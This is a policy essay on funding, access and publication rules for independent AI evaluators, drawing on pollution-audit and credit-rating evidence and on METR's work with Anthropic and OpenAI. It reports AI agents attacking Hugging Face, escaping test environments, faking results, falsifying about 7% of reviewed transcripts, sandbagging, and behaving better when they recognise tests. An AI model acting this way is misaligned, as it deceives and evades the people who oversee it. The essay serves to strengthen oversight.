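A second laboratory can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney and get roughly the right answer. A second AI evaluator could similarly rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model or check the same incident records, but no repeat measurement can settle whether a developer's safety plan keeps risk acceptably low. The Gujarat results therefore apply better to capability tests and compliance audits than to adequacy assessments. AI evaluators are also unlikely to invent results on the scale that Gujarat's auditors did.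 They seem more likely to be lenient in subtler ways, such as choosing easy tests or softening a conclusion, which would be harder to detect.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers.

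When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

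This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because no one randomly assigned the payment model. The higher ratings were also not necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. But a general correction of harsh ratings would probably not have been limited to the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest.

Later research supports the idea that future fees matter. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings, after allowing for observable differences, but did not default less often.

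An evaluator can be biased even when someone other than the developer pays it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make poorly rated ones expensive to hold, so they, like issuers, benefit from a generous rating. An AI law could create a similar problem if it gave developers, or the businesses that use their models, legal protection for passing an assessment, because everyone who wanted that protection would prefer a lenient evaluator.

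The Progressive Policy Institute defends the issuer-pays model. It argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the 2008–2009 crisis. But ratings can rank bonds correctly and still all be too high. The absolute level matters more for AI safety, because a government can know that one model is safer than another without knowing whether either is safe enough.

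### Payment rules in California and Illinois

SB 813, as enacted and reproduced by GovBuddy, lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses but bars terms that tie payment to the results. The limit to market rates should stop a developer from disguising a bribe as a generous fee. It does not ensure that the fee is high enough to cover the work, since Gujarat's auditors were earning the market rate when they skipped measurements. The agency that writes California's criteria could fix this by treating a fee as reasonable only if it covers the work.

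AB 1405 bars registered auditors from auditing a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The law does not expressly ban pay that depends on the audit's result, but a bonus for a clean report would presumably break the general rule.

AB 1405 also bars people who worked for the audited company in the past 12 months from joining the audit if they had material responsibility for what is being audited. Former employees who worked on something unrelated can still take part, which is a sensible compromise in a small field.

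The rules on taking a job with the audited company are weaker. Earlier versions of the law, which CalMatters also reproduces, barred an auditor from accepting one within 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so a person could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer a few days later. The prospect of a job can influence an auditor in the same way that future fees influence a firm, and frontier developers can offer very large salaries.

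The agency can adopt further standards of independence, so it could bring back the 12-month wait. But AB 1405 treats accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting all its independence rules, including any the agency adds. A new waiting period might therefore bind a small testing laboratory but not a large accounting firm.

Illinois bans financial interests between developer and auditor. The developer may still pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's results. The audit report must also explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest.

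| Rule | Term it changes | Gujarat experiment | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders choose the auditor | Chance of losing the client | Yes | No | No | No |
| Money comes from a pool | Chance of losing the client | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outsiders repeat some of the work | Chance of getting caught | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Penalty for inaccuracy | Second year | No | No | No |
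| Pay can't reward a good result | Bonus for leniency | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Limits on other ties | Future income from the client | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Financial interests only |

These laws adopt only one part of the Gujarat design, the rule that an auditor cannot earn more money for a good result, and AB 1405 does so only by implication. Their limits on other ties are useful, but Gujarat's old system also had safeguards against conflicts of interest, and they did not prevent widespread false reporting.

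Illinois also does little to raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the state, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Officials who suspected that an auditor had ignored a problem might be unable to check. The FRONTIER Act would do better because it would let federal officials order a second assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. That comes close to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but the bill does not require officials to repeat a fixed share of assessments.

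### How evaluators are funded now

Some evaluators take no fees from developers. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth (METR, 2026).

These credits create less of a conflict of interest than a fee would. METR could not use them to pay salaries, and they were worth only about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024. But METR used them to analyse a large volume of evidence, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could withhold them next time. The developer also controls access to its staff and unreleased models, so an evaluator that charges no fee can still lose credits and access after an adverse report.

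The credits raised a separate problem that paying full price for them would not have solved. The Next Web reports that METR ran a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If both models tended to overlook or excuse the same behaviour, the analysis might have missed it.

Commercial evaluators depend more directly on developers. Anthropic is paying Accenture for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses, so an adverse finding could put that work at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that after an unfavourable report, auditors have to ask themselves, "Is my business going to dry up?"

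Donations avoid that problem but create others. Critics say some evaluators, including people at METR, are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. If an evaluator's donors believe AI is very dangerous, the evaluator may worry about losing their support if it publishes a reassuring report. This would push its findings toward greater danger, the opposite of the effect of a developer's fees.

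Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished.

None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong. METR faces accusations of being both too alarmed about AI and too close to the companies that build it, and both pressures could exist at once. Disclosure would help readers judge these pressures. SB 813 requires designated IVOs to report changes in funding that bear on their independence, which could include a large new donation. Illinois's ban covers only financial interests between the developer and the auditor, so it does not apply to donors or spouses who have no such interest.

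### Pooled, levied and government money

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic also says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", though it currently pays Accenture directly.

A pool would stop a developer from withholding an evaluator's fee after a bad report. But if the developer still chose the evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to please it. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where plants would have kept shopping for lenient auditors if the researchers had changed only the source of payment. Anthropic's statement, as CNBC quotes it, addresses where the money should come from but not who should choose the evaluator.

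A voluntary pool would also be fragile. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the pool could lose a large share of its budget if one left in anger. The companies might also agree that they wanted gentler evaluations, and whoever ran the pool would know it.

A compulsory levy would solve the problem of companies leaving. Illinois already requires large frontier developers to pay a fee with their yearly disclosure statements, so legislators could add an evaluation charge to that fee. The cost would be small. Suppose the five largest American developers needed 150 evaluators between them, at a hypothetical $500,000 each per year. The total would be $75 million. Each developer's share, $15 million, would be less than 0.5% of average annual AI spending for a company that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

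Developers could still lobby to cut the levy after an embarrassing report, but they would have to do so in front of a legislature. Legislators could base the charge on spending, since smaller developers might object that a flat charge favours their richest competitors.

Funding evaluators from general taxes, as the United Kingdom does with its AI Security Institute, would remove any financial link with developers. It would also make evaluators depend on politicians, who may want an industry to grow or want to punish a particular company. The White House currently prefers the industry to regulate itself, so federal funding might be small, and an administration could cut it without explaining why. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to check the products of some of the world's richest companies.

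A levy seems the best of these options, provided that officials rather than developers assign the evaluators. Officials could draw at random from the evaluators that have the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest, since purely random assignment might send a biosecurity laboratory to audit a company's incident records. Each assignment should probably last more than a year, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors.

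For some kinds of work, only one or two groups might qualify, so choosing the evaluator at random would change very little. Repeat tests would matter more in those cases. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, without needing to redo the whole evaluation.

California's current laws don't allow it to impose a levy or assign evaluators, but its criteria for IVOs could require each applicant to disclose what share of its income comes from each developer and each major donor, along with any free credits it receives. A strict limit on income from a single developer would be harder to justify now, because there are so few developers that an evaluator with its first contract might get nearly all its income from one of them.

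## What evaluators can see, test and publish

An evaluator with no financial stake in the result can still miss anything the developer doesn't let it see. Some evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has, while a few now work in developers' offices.

### From a customer account to a desk inside

If a developer claims that its newest model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, anyone with a subscription can check part of the claim by asking the public product for help. If the product gives useful instructions, the claim is false. A refusal shows only that the model and its filters together blocked those requests on that day. The model may lack the relevant information, or a filter may be blocking it.

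*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the institute AVERI, reports that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information. It grades audits by how much confidence they justify, and even the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) requires more than a subscription.

At AAL-1, the evaluator queries several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning and can switch off the safety filters. It can therefore tell whether the model lacks certain knowledge or a filter is blocking it. After three weeks, the evaluator might report that it found no sign that the model could reliably help with pathogens, but it relies on the developer's statements for almost everything else.

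An AAL-2 assessment lasts for months and adds internal documents, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the developer uses its computing power, and staff interviews. The evaluator reruns some of the developer's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It could discover, for example, that the developer ran the pathogen test five times and reported only the most reassuring result.

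At AAL-3, the lead evaluator stays for years, has a full view of the models' internals and may look into any decision. It should notice if the company secretly trains a second large model. At AAL-4, evaluators assume the company is actively trying to deceive them, and use tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and surprise inspections by several separate teams. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control, with a possible agreement between the United States and China in mind.

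| Level | Time | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; fraud | $1 million or more |
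| AAL-3 | Years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

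The case for auditing more than a single model is that a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. A developer runs many versions at once, including research prototypes and internal tools, and the auditor may see only the best behaved. The developer may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still carry them out piece by piece when other software combines its answers. Good security on the public product also won't protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if they are stored on a badly guarded server.

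OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model that mainly drove the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An evaluator that tested only models intended for release would never have seen it. METR had argued a year and a half earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), that companies need to monitor their internal use of models and disclose how they manage its risks.

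Evaluators working inside AI companies have already found problems that outsiders could not have found, because the systems involved have no public version to test. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI.

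### Access by contract and by law

Neither of California's two auditor laws gives auditors a right of access. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must report material gaps in its access, which warns readers of the report but doesn't get the auditor any more access. An evaluator's access therefore depends on its contract. Developers negotiate these contracts one at a time and rarely publish the terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and outcome.

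Illinois's SB 315 sets rules for the auditor's access, but the audit covers only whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor therefore has the strongest case for access to the developer's test records, incident logs and the people who keep them. It would probably struggle to show that it needed to run its own tests on an unreleased model, unless the framework had promised such tests.

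The federal FRONTIER Act would give an evaluator reason to ask for more access and a better chance of getting it. An IVO has to judge whether catastrophic risk is acceptable, which is hard without examining the models a company uses internally. The government could fine a very large developer that denied its IVO access. Under both texts, the developer still chooses its evaluator. The American AI Security Act would remove that choice by having the NSA review models itself, but the NSA would learn much less than an embedded evaluator about how the company behaves from day to day.

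Developers have good reasons to want limits on any right of access for evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI has reported two cases in which its models got onto the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside testers, partly because of how the testers had configured the test environments. An evaluator that receives a model with reduced safeguards takes on some of the developer's responsibility for containing it.

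Evaluators and developers can protect confidential information in several ways. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Developers can lend evaluators monitored laptops or have them work on site. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions in which they could exploit them.

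A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which an evaluator can test a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small systems. Ideally the enclave would also hide the tests from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model to pass them.

A law also has to specify what happens when a developer refuses an auditor's request. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. This rule is sensible and would be easy to adopt, even in California, where the agency could add it to the professional standards for registered auditors.

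### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in voluntarily giving an evaluator access. In an essay on 12 September 2026 that argued for slowing down AI development, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to open the company's systems to outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would also expand evaluators' access. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu welcomed Amodei's promise but replied that access would have limited effect if Anthropic couldn't control its models.

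On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a supervised bank, can ask its inspectors to leave.

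NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier Reuters story, lists much the same material only as grounds for redaction. METR could still take the architecture into account if it were only barred from describing it, but without access it could miss a design change that affects safety. For example, some architectures would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, making it harder to monitor.

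This is well beyond AAL-1 on AVERI's scale. It resembles AAL-3 in its continuous presence but falls short of that level, which requires a full view of the models, several accredited auditors and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and its other partnerships, including one with Accenture's Faculty, are at an early stage and have narrower terms. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

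METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own statements about this speedup, which directly affects how soon more dangerous models might arrive.

### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November, Amodei proposed making this kind of access compulsory. Independent evaluators with "employee-like access" are one of the five principles in his outline, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The others are risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models, a waiting period before a powerful new model helps build its successors, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances.

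According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

The outline goes much further than Anthropic's earlier proposals. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Its later draft bill reportedly relied on periodic reviews. A periodic reviewer sees what the company has prepared for the visit and could miss events that an embedded reviewer might see, such as an executive overruling a safety test.

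The waiting period would also help evaluators if the law let them use it for testing. Evaluators say they often need at least 20 working days to test a model properly. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and even 60 days would give them about 40 working days. Anthropic plans to try 14 days voluntarily, which is only about ten working days.

Amodei's text is an outline without statutory language, so it does not specify who would choose the embedded evaluators or what they could publish. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, responded that slowing development was not enough.

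### METR at OpenAI

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research a much shorter look at the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven specific questions. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes.

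OpenAI was generous within those limits. It had planned for the researchers to spend two days on site but invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set after they complained of gaps. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. In one sense this was deeper access than most evaluators get in several months, which is a reason not to judge an assessment by its length alone.

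The scope of METR's investigation mattered more. METR could establish a good deal about what the agents did, but the public also wanted to know why OpenAI's safeguards had failed and whether the repairs would work. The public has only OpenAI's own report on those questions, and METR neither saw it before publication nor had a mandate to check it. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that a law should compel it once an incident is serious enough.

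METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst cases, METR similarly wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that data, an investigator can describe how a model misbehaved but will have trouble explaining where the behaviour came from.

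### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also rely on its employees to answer questions and tell them what isn't in the files. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside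 safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the allegation was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

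An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. But in both versions, contact with an outside evaluator was part of the case against people whose work involved such contact. Other employees may now tell evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead said it remained committed to outside evaluation, and it chose METR again in November.

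It would help both sides if developers listed in writing what their staff may not tell an evaluator and let them discuss everything else. In October METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, without a manager in the room. The retaliation protections in California's law, AB 1405, cover people who work for the auditor but not a developer's employee who tells an auditor too much.

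### Who decides what the public reads

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The terms they have agreed to since early 2026 vary widely.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve | Not reported |
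| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Some information, but the evaluator can object in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR | Narrowly defined categories, but METR can object in public |
| METR's review of the Hugging Face incident | METR, within OpenAI's terms | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| METR's four-company exercise | METR | Non-public evidence that a company does not approve for release |

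Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR opens its reports with a statement on whether the developer made any undisclosed redactions that matter to METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports no important redactions beyond those it notes. For the Hugging Face review, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The statement doesn't show readers what was removed, but it stops a developer from secretly removing material that matters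 to the conclusions.

Readers of a published report can't see what the evaluator chose to leave out. METR admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though it stands by its substantive claims. Few organisations would disclose this. An evaluator would have less reason to make such compromises if it had a right to return regardless of what it wrote.

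Evaluators publish criticism under the present terms. In a review dated May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text and kept the original online so that readers could compare the two. The exchange publicly improved the argument, which a confidential audit could not have done. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a similar outcome for a later review, in which METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

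Publication is too slow for an emergency, so an evaluator may need to warn a government directly. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both include a duty to do so, but California's SB 813 and AB 1405 do not. A Californian evaluator that found something alarming would have to check whether its confidentiality agreement allowed it to tell the state. Legislators could solve this by barring enforcement of any contract term that stops an evaluator from reporting an imminent danger to officials. That would not require developers to hire an evaluator, so it would fit easily into a law that regulates only evaluators.

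### What a test result can establish

Even with ample access and full freedom to publish, an evaluator must rely on tests that are better at proving danger than safety. A working cyberattack written by a model proves that it has the skill, but a failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A more skilful team could get a different result from the same model a month later.

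A good test score doesn't always predict what a model can do in practice either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological tests that developers described in their model cards, the documents released with a model. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's consisted of questions with fixed answers that a computer could mark. Their results are easy to compare over time and between companies. But answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical. Other kinds of test may be closer to the real task, but Epoch AI found that developers published too little about them for outsiders to interpret the results.

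A test can also overstate a model's danger. A model that does very well on a written test may be of little use to a novice who can't follow its instructions, and the developer may then restrict it unnecessarily. An honest evaluator should say what it is inferring from the test results and how confident it is.

Another problem with behavioural tests is that models tend to behave better when they recognise them. According to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers in 2025 that it thought they were testing it, and it showed signs of finding the conversation artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios. That figure includes only cases in which the model's suspicion was visible. Two capable outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, took part in the evaluation.

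A strong argument for embedded evaluators is that they can study records of AI agents' everyday work at the company, which a model has less reason to treat as a test. But these records may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face review, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It later urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. METR has also reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

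An official credential would not remove any of these difficulties. It could confirm that an evaluator employs good people, guards its data and uses the best methods available, but these may still give the wrong answer. Two evaluators with the same credential could also reach different conclusions because one had read the internal logs and the other had only queried the model.

METR's investigators at OpenAI misread a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages. They thought it referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. They could correct the error because OpenAI had let them come back, not because they had become better qualified since the first visit.

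## Why a developer would hire an evaluator when no law requires it

OpenAI chose to invite METR back, and California's two auditor laws leave every such choice to the developer. The laws will achieve little unless something else persuades developers to hire evaluators. SB 813 tries to use only one incentive, the fear of lawsuits.

### Protection in court

People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, but they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. AB 316, which became law in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), stops a defendant that used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that defence, developers have more use for evidence of care, and SB 813 originally offered them a great deal in exchange for it.

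| Version of SB 813 | What the developer gained | How the injured person could still win |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence if its model was certified | Prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that it took reasonable care | Produce evidence that it did not |
| January and June 2026 | Nothing | Prove the case as usual |
| July 2026 | An audit under a "published" standard counts as relevant evidence | Prove the case as usual, and dispute the audit's value |
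| As enacted | The same, for a standard "identified" under the law | The same |

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have protected anyone sued over a certified model or application, including businesses that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable, because neither had intended the death. The committee called this "near total immunity".

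Senator McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the presumption would have protected only developers, and contrary evidence could have overcome it. This was a far smaller benefit, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would have mattered mainly when they had little evidence.

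By January 2026 the bill no longer included the protection. That month's analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) quotes TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, complaining that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Six months later, amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added the current clause, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm.

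Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and deletes a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer shows the jury that an outside auditor checked its containment controls a month earlier and found that they worked. The jury could treat the audit as a sign of care, or it could decide that the audit proves little, perhaps because the auditor spent only two days on it or examined an older system. Mondaq's law-firm summary says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

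An audit can also hurt the developer. If the auditor had warned that the controls were weak and the developer had done nothing, the report would be strong evidence for the hospital. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a legal reason not to commission an audit. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed", but a court would presumably want to know what the auditor found.

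The clause in SB 813 may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices. If so, the bill mostly saves a developer from arguing about whether the jury may hear about its audit, which is a weak reason to pay for one.

### The safe-harbour debate

Supporters of the 2025 bill accepted legal protection for developers in exchange for higher standards. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes Fathom's plan, under which companies would have earned that protection by meeting a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that this would reward early action and give developers predictability. The exchange could be good if certifiers were strict, because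 fewer people would be injured, although some of those injured would lose compensation.

Opponents thought companies would be buying immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. A coalition of advocacy groups gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brought down a passenger plane, in which the developer would have kept its protection even if the attorney general had already begun to remove the certifier's designation.

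The opponents were right about that bill, which had almost no way of catching a lenient certifier. Stronger protection would persuade more developers to get certified, but it would also make a carelessly issued certificate more harmful. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if officials repeated a random share of the assessments, as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

The opposite complaint is that the enacted clause makes audits compulsory in practice. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) argues that companies may feel they have to get audits to protect themselves once the law tells courts to consider them. BSA asked legislators to state that lacking an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted law says only that SB 813 does not create liability solely for failing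 to meet a standard, which leaves open what a jury may infer from a missing audit.

BSA has identified a real gap, but probably overstates the pressure on developers. The clause covers audits that took place. A lawyer could ask why a developer skipped an audit that its competitors paid for, but could have asked the same question without SB 813. The question will become more damaging if audits become normal, since juries often compare a company with its competitors. So far, few developers have had the kind of audit that would make others look careless for skipping it.

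If BSA is right, SB 813 will work better than its text suggests. A voluntary scheme needs some pressure on companies to take part, and a developer that gets an audit because it fears a jury verdict still lets an outsider check its controls.

### Insurers, governments, customers and investors

An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits has a reason to want an audit, since it will pay for the developer's mistakes. It could charge an audited developer less or refuse to cover one that had no audit. SB 813 doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so this incentive would affect only those that want coverage.

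Insurers would also want auditors to look for common, moderately expensive failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, more than for the very rare disasters that frontier safety laws address. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $100 billion catastrophe, so the rare disasters would have much less effect on its premiums.

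**Government buyers.** A state can create demand for audits by buying AI only from audited developers. As enacted, SB 813 gives audited products no preference in state contracts. The January 2026 version of the bill included a standards commission that would have advised state agencies that buy AI, but legislators removed it.

California could still add such a preference, and it should. The preference would not force any developer to hire an evaluator, and the state has an interest in the safety of what it buys. The main limit is that a developer could decide the state's business isn't worth the scrutiny.

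A developer might hire an evaluator to reassure business customers. Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls, such as those protecting customers' data. Anthropic also paid for an outside check that no law required when it had its AI management system certified, which it announced in January 2025. An official credential for evaluators could make such checks more persuasive.

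But customers mostly want to know about risks to themselves. A bank that buys a coding assistant will ask whether it leaks data or writes insecure code. The bank gains little from an audit showing that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen, because the victims would mostly be people who never bought the product. Customer demand is therefore likely to produce many audits of security and reliability and few of catastrophic risk.

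Mondaq's summary advises investors to find out whether a company has commissioned a covered AI audit, what the auditor found and whether the company fixed any problems, and to ask further questions if there is no record of an audit. This is a law firm's advice from 2026, so it doesn't show how many investors follow it.

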